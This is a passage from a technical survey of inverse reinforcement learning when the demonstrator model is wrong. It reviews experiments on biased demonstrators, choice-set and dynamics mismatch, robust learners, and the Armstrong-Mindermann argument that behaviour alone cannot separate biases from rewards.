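A horizon chosen in this way is a setting of the algorithm, not an estimate of the demonstrator's patience. The learned reward is meant to be used with that horizon, much as the reward of 2.5 for the small prize is meant to be used with a discount factor of 0.5. Planning with that reward and a longer horizon repeats the error of the earlier example, in which the agent waited for the large prize and lost 0.81.

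## Experiments with biased and mistaken demonstrators

The theorems on misspecification cover the worst case, and experiments can show how much harm a typical error does. Measuring that harm requires the true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that researchers can't get it by asking people, because interpreting the answers requires an assumption about the same biases that the experiment is meant to study. Like most other researchers, they therefore simulate the demonstrator.

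### Biases as changes to the planning equation

The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the average reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the best action. Chan and colleagues create biased demonstrators by changing one part of this equation at a time.

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Noise | A softer average replaces the maximum over actions |
| Illusion of control | Each transition probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled |
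| Optimism or pessimism | Each probability is multiplied by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescaled |
| Prospect bias | Gains r count as log(1 + r), losses as −c log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Extremal | The best single moment counts instead of the sum |
| Myopia | A lower discount factor, or planning only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Future value shrinks hyperbolically |

For example, if outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally likely, an optimist with ω = 3.16 plans as if the better one had a 96% probability.

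The first experiment used 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and 64 candidate rewards. The observer knew the demonstrator's bias and its strength, and updated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Chan and colleagues measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the observer's final probability for the true reward, which measures error in the inferred reward, not regret.

With 30-step demonstrations, every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which it revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. Optimism with ω = 3.16 helped most, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and noise with T = 0.1. The name "illusion of control" is misleading at n = 0.1, because the demonstrator treats an 80% chance as about 53% and so underestimates its control.

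Biased behaviour can be more informative about the reward than optimal behaviour, because it varies more with the reward. In a small grid with a hole in the ice, an optimal demonstrator avoids the hole whichever of two prizes is larger. An optimistic demonstrator risks the hole and heads for the larger prize, so the observer can tell which prize is larger.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car merges between two others. The demonstrator planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the observer knew how many. The log loss in the table is from a test with four candidate rewards, where assigning them equal probability would score 1.39. The other two columns are from a second method, which estimates a single reward. Cosine similarity is 1 when the learned weights are in the same proportions as the true ones. The return is 1 for the best trajectory and 0 for driving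 straight on at constant speed, so the difference between 1 and the return measures regret in the source environment.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of 7, all four rewards led to much the same merge, so the observer learned almost nothing. With shorter horizons, a demonstrator who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake. The log losses are close to what an observer would get if the behaviour split the four rewards into two pairs (0.69) or into three and one (0.82).

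The reward closest to the true one did not give the best return. The second method also started its search from the true weights, so its results may be better than a real observer could expect.

### Treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy

Next, Chan and colleagues had the observer assume that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. In both the random environments and the driving simulator, this increased the error in the inferred reward by more than the error differed between any two biases. The observer could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. They show the loss only in graphs, but the initial beliefs, an even guess among 64 rewards, have a log loss of log 64, or 4.16.

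Demonstrations can leave an observer with a worse estimate of the reward than no evidence would, if the observer has the wrong model of the demonstrator. Suppose a near prize is worth 2 and a far prize is worth either 1 or 4, with equal probability. The far prize is actually worth 4, but the demonstrator plans only a few steps ahead, doesn't see it and takes the near one. The observer wrongly assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with T = 1. Ignoring discounting, such a demonstrator would choose the near prize 12% of the time if the far one were worth 4, and 73% of the time if it were worth 1. After one demonstration, the observer's probability for the true reward falls from 50% to 14%, and the log loss rises from 0.69 to 1.97. After three, the probability is 0.4% and the log loss is 5.4. An observer who knew about the short horizon would learn nothing from these demonstrations,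 and the log loss would stay at 0.69.

The model of the bias doesn't have to be exact. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. All of these comparisons measured error in the reward. Learning the bias from data is harder, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) reports mixed results.

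### Options the demonstrator never had

An observer can also be wrong about what the demonstrator was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

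Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grids of 400 cells containing lava and a goal. The demonstrator chose the best path from one set of options, while the observer assumed a different set. They compared the true returns of two agents, one planning with the reward this observer inferred and the other with the reward inferred by an observer who knew the correct set. The difference is regret in the source environment, but it can be negative because the baseline is correct inference rather than the best possible policy.

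| Could the demonstrator choose the best path? | Options the observer assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some real ones and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones and more | 0.228 |
| No | Some real ones and some others | 2.059 |

The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. If the demonstrator would choose the same path from either set, swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret, so the average is zero when both orders are equally likely. The error is harmless only on average, because a particular observer may always err in the same direction. Individual cases in these rows varied with a standard deviation of 0.49.

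The last row contains the catastrophic cases, where the median regret was still zero but the largest was 24.7. In one example, the demonstrator had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The observer assumed a different set of paths, in which every alternative was shorter and crossed less lava. The chosen path therefore looked like the worst one available, and the observer concluded that the demonstrator wanted a long path through lava.

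Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the demonstrator considered too many options rather than too few, since this makes the catastrophic case less likely. But in a fifth grid, assuming one extra option led to a regret of 0.666. The demonstrator considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because people take the word "goal" to mean the end, and all of these paths crossed lava. The observer assumed the demonstrator had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and inferred that the demonstrator had rejected it.

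### Demonstrations from a different environment

The demonstrator may also have acted in an environment that works differently from the learner's. For example, a self-driving car might learn from demonstrations in another model of car. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's dynamics and is given only how often the demonstrator visited each state. The learner looks for a state-only reward whose soft-optimal policy, in the learner's environment, visits each state as often as the demonstrator did.

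They measure the true return in the learner's environment, which is a new one for the demonstrator's behaviour. The comparison is with a learner whose demonstrations came from its own environment. The loss is at most

γR_max/(1 − γ)² × d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The distance d adds up the changes in the next-state probabilities for each action in each state, and takes the largest total. If one percentage point of probability moves from one next state to another, d is 0.02.

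When the demonstrator is optimal, a learner that matches the demonstrator's state visits also matches its true return, so the loss is the difference between the best returns available in the two environments. Changing the dynamics alters the expected value of the next state by at most d × R_max/(1 − γ), and this effect accumulates over time, which gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

This also explains why the bound can be very loose. With the wires crossed in the two-button environment, d has its maximum value of 2, and the bound is 180 for γ = 0.9. The actual loss is zero because the demonstrator and the learner both reach A. An optimal demonstrator visits A in the original wiring, and a learner that matches those visits presses button 2 to get there.

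The bound doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem that no standard model tolerates an error in the dynamics. Their theorem concerns whether the learned reward has the right optimal policies. Viano and colleagues bound the loss only for a policy that copies the demonstrator's state visits, and only in the environment where the learner fits the reward. The bound also requires that the learner be able to match those visits. If button 1 reached A only 80% of the time in the learner's environment and button 2 never did, no policy could match a demonstrator who always reached A.

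### A robust learner

A learner that matches the demonstrator's state visits also reproduces the demonstrator's accidental failures. In an example from Viano and colleagues, one action leads to a good state, worth 1 at every step, and the other leads to a bad state, worth −1. In the demonstrator's environment, the good action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner's environment has no such failures, so the learner deliberately chooses the bad action 10% of the time to match the visits. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 1.8. The paper calls its bound tight, but the bound allows a loss of 18 here, so the example only confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to d.

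Their robust algorithm adds an imaginary opponent that takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. It repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how often the player and the opponent together visit each state.
2. Raise the reward of states that the demonstrator visited more often, and lower the reward of those it visited less often.
3. Find the player's best policy against the opponent's worst, with an entropy bonus for the player.

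At the end, the learner keeps only the player's policy. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The player can then always choose the good action, and the loss disappears.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust method on four grids with a separate reward for each cell and a fifth whose reward depended on nearby objects. Each move had a chance of leading to a random cell, up to 20% for the demonstrator and 10% for the learner. As the demonstrator's environment became noisier, the standard method's true return fell, while the robust method performed almost as well as an agent that knew the true reward. The robust method did slightly worse than the standard one when the demonstrator's environment had little noise. A version for continuous states also did better than its standard counterpart.

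The main comparison used the best of four values of α for each case, but a learner without the true reward couldn't tell which value was best. Viano and colleagues recommend setting 1 − α to about half the estimated distance d. Their general guarantee for the robust method is weaker than the one for the standard method, except when the learner can't match the demonstrator's visits. The evidence for the robust method is therefore the example and the simulations.

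### False beliefs about the dynamics

The demonstrators in these experiments understood their own environments. A demonstrator that acts in the learner's environment but misunderstands it causes a different problem, because it reaches states it didn't want. For example, a demonstrator that hasn't noticed the crossed wires ends up in B, and a learner that matched its state visits would end up there too.

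Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer such beliefs separately from the reward. They first watch the demonstrator perform tasks whose rewards they know, and look for the dynamics under which its actions would be nearly soft-optimal. They then use these believed dynamics to infer the reward in a new task. In the two-button environment, if they asked the demonstrator to go to B and it pressed button 2, they could infer that it still believes in the original wiring.

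A single known task may not be enough to determine the demonstrator's beliefs, because the method can explain the demonstrator's actions as the result of believing that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They can also restrict the possible beliefs to confusions between actions, where the demonstrator expects one button to do what another actually does.

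They tested the method on a grid of 49 cells with a simulated demonstrator that had mixed up the controls, so that "left" might move it down. They measured how much true reward an agent earned when it optimised the learned reward in the same grid, so the result concerns regret in the source environment. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed on its own but recovered accurate rewards when given the inferred beliefs about the controls. A method that estimated the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method, which inferred the beliefs first.

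Overlooking part of the environment has a similar effect. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who tends to ignore ice when planning. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4 and can hit a cone or a parked car. The paper gives standard inverse reinforcement learning the true reward and lets it fit a bonus for driving on ice, along with the temperature, the rate of random actions and the discount factor.

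The best fit to 100 drives was still poor. The fitted policy sometimes failed to reach the goal, and it crossed only the first of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues measured only how well the policy fitted the behaviour in the same scenario, not regret or error in the reward. A more flexible reward might have fitted better, but it would still have represented the driver's inattention as a liking for ice.

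A demonstrator's beliefs can also change during the demonstrations. *Accounting for Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found small examples where demonstrators who were still learning about the environment revealed more about their preferences than noisily rational ones. As with the other biases, this depends on the observer's model of the demonstrator, and the paper also found evidence that a wrong model can lead to poor inference.

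### Evidence from people

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players seemed to underestimate gravity and often crashed. Their actions made more sense under the physics of a slower game, so Reddy and colleagues used those physics as the model of what the players believed. During play, a program worked out where each action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would take it closest to there in the real one.

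With this help, players' rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly. They also switched between actions more freely, taking 84 actions per minute instead of 18. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The study measured success at the game, not error in a learned reward, and the players stayed in one environment. The assisted craft also flew 30% slower on average, which could make landing easier even if the model of the players' beliefs was wrong. A comparison with players whose craft was only slowed down would help separate the effect of speed from that of the belief model.

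Other evidence from people is limited. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and co-authors that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. These differences show that the models are wrong, but not how much regret the errors cause. Hong and colleagues used human data as well as simulations, but their theory concerns error in the reward weights. Banerjee and colleagues took scenes from recorded traffic, but generated the demonstrations using a trained driving program with added biases. They call validation on human behaviour an important next step.

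Two robotics papers from 2026 address flaws in demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* starts from the fact that demonstrations carry information only about the features the user paid attention to. Someone moving a coffee cup across a crowded table may watch one obstacle and forget another, and a standard learner would infer that the user doesn't care about the forgotten one. The method prompts the user for extra demonstrations that focus on the neglected features, and the paper includes a user study with a real robot arm. *GIFT*, which is about transfer to new settings, attributes many wrong rewards to accidental patterns in a small set of demonstrations and tries to infer the user's broader intent instead.

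### Wrong models and changed dynamics together

Few studies measure the effect of a wrong demonstrator model and changed dynamics together. Among these experiments, only Viano and colleagues measured regret in an environment other than the demonstrator's, and their learner was mistaken about the dynamics, not about how the demonstrator chose. Most work on transfer does not consider the demonstrator model. Hao and colleagues, for example, divide the error in the target into one part from the target's transitions and one from estimating the reward, and neither part includes error from a wrong choice rule.

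A wrong model of the demonstrator can be harmless until the dynamics change. An example that Chan and colleagues use to show the value of noisy behaviour illustrates this. The demonstrator gets a reward of θ, which is either 1 or 2, for arriving in state 1. Arriving in state 2 gives a reward of 0 after pressing button 1 and −1 after pressing button 2. In the source environment, button 1 leads to state 1 and button 2 leads to state 2. An optimal demonstrator always presses button 1, so its behaviour reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with T = 1 presses button 1 88% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 2.

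In the target environment, button 1 leads to state 2, while button 2 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to state 2. Pressing button 2 is now worth 0.4θ − 0.6 per step. This is 0.2 if θ is 2 and −0.2 if θ is 1, so the agent needs to know θ.

Now suppose that θ is 2 but the demonstrator's temperature is 1.5. The demonstrator presses button 1 in 88% of its choices, and an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 concludes that θ is 1. In the source environment, the agent still presses button 1 and has zero regret, so a test there would not reveal the error. In the target environment, the agent should press button 2 but presses button 1, and loses 0.2 at every step, or a discounted total of 2 with γ = 0.9.

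The bound from Villin and colleagues that adds a fixed error for a wrong demonstrator model covers both problems, even for targets outside the learner's list. If only the temperature is wrong, this error is at most proportional to the square of the mismatch, so doubling the mismatch from 10% to 20% quadruples the maximum error. In their summary, the learned reward transfers as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual sampling error and any ambiguity that the source environments leave.

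Many biases violate the bound's condition that one slightly wrong reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every source environment. The demonstrator with a short planning horizon takes the small prize when the large one is far away, but the large one when both are near. The observer would therefore infer different rewards from the two environments. Researchers could measure how much regret this causes by fitting a reward to simulated demonstrators like those of Chan and colleagues in one set of environments and testing it in another.

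## Inferring the demonstrator's biases together with the reward

If a wrong model of the demonstrator leads to a wrong reward, the natural remedy is to learn the model along with the reward instead of assuming it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inferred reward might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

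An observer who tries to learn both how the demonstrator plans and what the demonstrator wants has only behaviour as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a demonstrator by a pair. The reward R is what it wants, and the planner p is the rule that turns any reward into a policy, including all the demonstrator's biases. The observer sees only the result:

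π = p(R)

A planner-reward pair fits if the planner, given the reward, produces the observed policy. This analysis assumes the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more demonstrations would add no information.

If the planner can be any function from rewards to policies, every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner maps all rewards to that policy. Suppose this leaves open whether the reward for being in A is 1 or −1 in the two-button environment, and an agent presses button 1 with probability q. Its regret is 0.9(1 − q) if the reward is 1 and 0.9q if the reward is −1. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by choosing q = 0.5, which gives a regret of 0.45 in either case, half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem of Everitt and co-authors that no policy can guarantee less than half the largest possible regret when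 every reward remains possible.

Some simple pairs of planner and reward are badly wrong, so an observer can't rely on simplicity to exclude strange planners. The table lists five simple pairs that fit a demonstrator who presses button 1 in every state.

| Planner | Reward | Loss for an agent that maximises this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for being in A | 0 |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the demonstrator does | 0 |
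| Presses button 1 whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Up to 0.9 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the demonstrator does | 0.9 |
| Follows the worst possible plan | −1 for being in A | 0.9 |

The first pair is the true one. The second makes the demonstrator fully rational, because the demonstrator always earns the maximum possible under that pair's reward. This is harmless here, but if the demonstrator made mistakes, every mistake would count as intended. The third pair describes a demonstrator who wants nothing, and the last two describe demonstrators who always get the opposite of what they want.

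### The negated pair

Every pair has a negated counterpart like the one in the last row. Its reward is −R, and its planner, written −p, reverses the sign of any reward before planning as p would:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The same is true of a noisy demonstrator. With T = 1, the soft-optimal demonstrator who likes being in A presses button 1 with log-odds of 0.9. In the negated pair, being in A has a reward of −1, and the demonstrator is as bad at getting what it wants as the original is good, which means changing T from 1 to −1 in the soft-optimal formulas. All the values change sign, so button 1 is worth 0.9 less than button 2. Dividing −0.9 by a temperature of −1 gives log-odds of 0.9 again. With the wires crossed, both pairs give log-odds of −0.9.

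An agent that maximises the negated reward avoids A and loses 0.9 with either wiring. The negated reward therefore leads to the worst possible behaviour even in the environment where the demonstrations took place, whereas with a noisy demonstrator and the right model, the remaining ambiguity did harm only when the environment changed.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that T is positive, meaning that the demonstrator tends to get what it wants. The behaviour itself provides no evidence for this assumption, though few people would question it.

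### Does simplicity favour the true pair?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy with one short extra instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
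2. A few short instructions turn the policy into a wrong pair, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward" together with a reward of zero.
3. Some wrong pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The true pair, which separates wishes from biases in a way that people would accept, is more complex.

The first three steps hold in any programming language where the extra instructions are short, but someone could design a language in which they fail because the code for the true pair is just "0". Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because a planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since each of these wrong pairs has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.

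The fourth step is a conjecture, and three arguments support it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A true planner would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate, wine and so on. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds, so any separation of wishes from biases contains information about who made it. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that nobody has found a simple way to make the separation, despite a long search.

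These arguments show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest description of the behaviour. If human behaviour comes from something like a planner acting on a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain that planner and reward. The wrong pairs built from the policy would then have slightly longer descriptions than the true pair.

This objection doesn't rule out the negated pair, which differs from the true pair only by two changes of sign. Simplicity can therefore favour one over the other by only a few bits. A common rule halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so if the true pair were 10 bits shorter, it would be about 1,000 times as likely. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language designed for minimising costs, the negated pair might be shorter. The observer would then be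 just as confident in the opposite reward, and no later observation of behaviour would correct the mistake.

### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. People often agree about what someone else wants and what mistakes that person makes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

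Psychology can narrow the range of possible planners, but its findings already depend on assumptions about what people want. For example, when people offer to pay more because their social security number ends in high digits, calling this a bias assumes that they don't want the number to affect what they pay.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These two rewards are opposites, but both fit the call. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning could tell whether she had used the cards or Bob's manner, if they understood what the parts of that reasoning referred to.

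### What more environments can separate

The rank condition for identifying a reward from two environments assumes that the observer knows the planner. If the planner is unknown, observing more environments cannot rule out the negated planner paired with the negated reward, because this pair produces the same policy as the true pair under any dynamics and discount factor.

Observing the demonstrator in more environments can separate bias from preference if the planner belongs to a narrower family. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the best prize it can see but sees only a limited number of steps ahead. It takes a prize worth 2 that is one step away and ignores another that is six steps away. Either the far prize is worth less than 2, or the demonstrator can't see it. If the observer moves the far prize close and the demonstrator takes it, that prize must be worth more than 2. Moving it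 back one step at a time then shows how far the demonstrator can see. This works because the family excludes demonstrators who prefer the worse prize.

Other narrow families remain ambiguous. For example, the behaviour of the demonstrator who never notices the crossed wires also fits a liking for button 1. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives a similar example in which the amount of noise is unknown. Suppose 80% of a demonstrator's presses are on button 1. The demonstrator may always intend to press button 1, with a random press replacing 40% of its choices, or it may intend to press button 1 87.5% of the time, with a random press replacing 20%.

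Known bonuses, which can reveal the scale of an optimal demonstrator's reward, can also rule out the negated pair. Let D be how much more A is worth than B, and suppose the observer adds a bonus b for being in B. The log-odds of pressing button 1 are then

0.9(D − b)/T

If they fall from 0.9 to 0 when the bonus rises from 0 to 1, the only solution is T = 1 and D = 1. The negated pair, T = −1 and D = −1, would make them rise to 1.8 instead. This method works as long as the demonstrator plans for the bonus the same way as for everything else.

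### Learning the planner with a neural network

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the demonstrator's planner. They assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, and also either that the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The network imitates a standard planning method, which repeatedly passes value from each cell of a grid to its neighbours. Because its weights are adjustable, it can also learn to plan badly, for example by underestimating the chance of slipping. The observer can either adjust the weights to fit a known reward or keep the weights fixed and adjust the reward.

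The observer trained the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. Under the other assumption, it had 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents and used it to guess the rewards. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The experiment used 12 simulated demonstrators on grids of 196 cells. Six made choices without noise: an optimal planner, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one that planned only a short way ahead, one that was overconfident about the most likely outcome of a move, and one that was underconfident about it. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table gives the percentage of the maximum true reward earned by an agent that planned with the learned reward.

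| Observer | Average over all 12 | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Learns both from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Uses an exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

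Both sets of assumptions gave better results on average than a fixed demonstrator model in the same network. Without either of the further assumptions, the learned reward was almost worthless. Yet the observer that learned from scratch best predicted what the demonstrators would do after the walls moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, while the other methods predicted at most 64%. Accurate predictions in new environments therefore don't guarantee that the learned reward is right.

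Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate network instead of an exact planner. Their full results support this only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat the network trained on known rewards by about 5 to 15 percentage points for all six noiseless demonstrators, but did worse than the network for five of the six noisy ones. For the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the planner scored 8.7% and the network 91.4%. A wrong assumption about noise could therefore lower the score far more than the network's approximations do.

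The test also gave the observer thousands of complete policies, which no person could provide, and did not measure regret under new dynamics. Skalse and Abate expect every demonstrator model to be somewhat misspecified, even if it is learned from data, so the limits on how much error each model tolerates still matter.

### Evidence from known rewards and several people

Economists often have a third unknown, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics. The two-button environment has eight rewards, 24 independent transition probabilities and a discount factor, but only four observed choice probabilities. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where they can do without this assumption because they can be almost certain what the reward is. Anderson and co-authors (2025) assume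 that a professional tennis player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the player's beliefs, they can infer how the player thinks each direction of serve affects the chance of winning.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* presents a method that requests extra demonstrations to distinguish features the person overlooked from features the person doesn't care about. The method fits one reward to both the original and the extra demonstrations, but lets the person's attention differ between the two sets. It assigns high attention to the features it asked about and low attention to the rest, so it relies on people following the request.

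*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality assume that the person's policy stays fixed. That assumption fails if the person is still learning the task.

Several people who judge the same kind of behaviour can provide evidence about one another's reliability. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, infer a shared reward from experts who say which of two trajectories they prefer. Each expert k has a trust parameter αₖ, and the log-odds that this expert prefers trajectory i to trajectory j are

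αₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two trajectories. A reliable expert has a positive αₖ, an expert who answers at random has an αₖ of zero, and one who consistently gives the wrong answer has a negative αₖ. The negated pair appears here too, because reversing the sign of the reward and of every αₖ leaves all the answers equally likely.

Hosseini and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. Training starts with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero everywhere, so the first updates follow the majority. The method found the right sign in all 200 runs with three reliable simulated experts and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. Across every possible mixture of ten reliable, random and adversarial experts, it was right about 99% of the time when the reliable ones outnumbered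 the adversarial ones.

With three reliable experts and one adversarial one, starting training from large random rewards reduced the success rate to 36%. The data were just as informative, but the random start often led training to the wrong sign.

Relying on the majority does not protect against a bias that all the experts share. If they all overlook the same danger, their answers agree, and the method treats the mistake as part of the reward.

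Banerjee and colleagues assume the reward is known and estimate only the biases. Their simulated drivers choose which objects to consider when planning, weighing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of considering each object. Each driver also has a fixed tendency to notice or ignore each kind of object. The researchers tried to recover these tendencies for 1,000 drivers from 125 drives each.

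The estimates were more accurate for traffic cones, where the collision penalty is 10, than for parked cars, where it is 100. Drivers have such a strong reason to consider parked cars that a tendency to ignore them barely affects what they do. Scenes where overlooking a parked car reduces the reward less would reveal more about that tendency.
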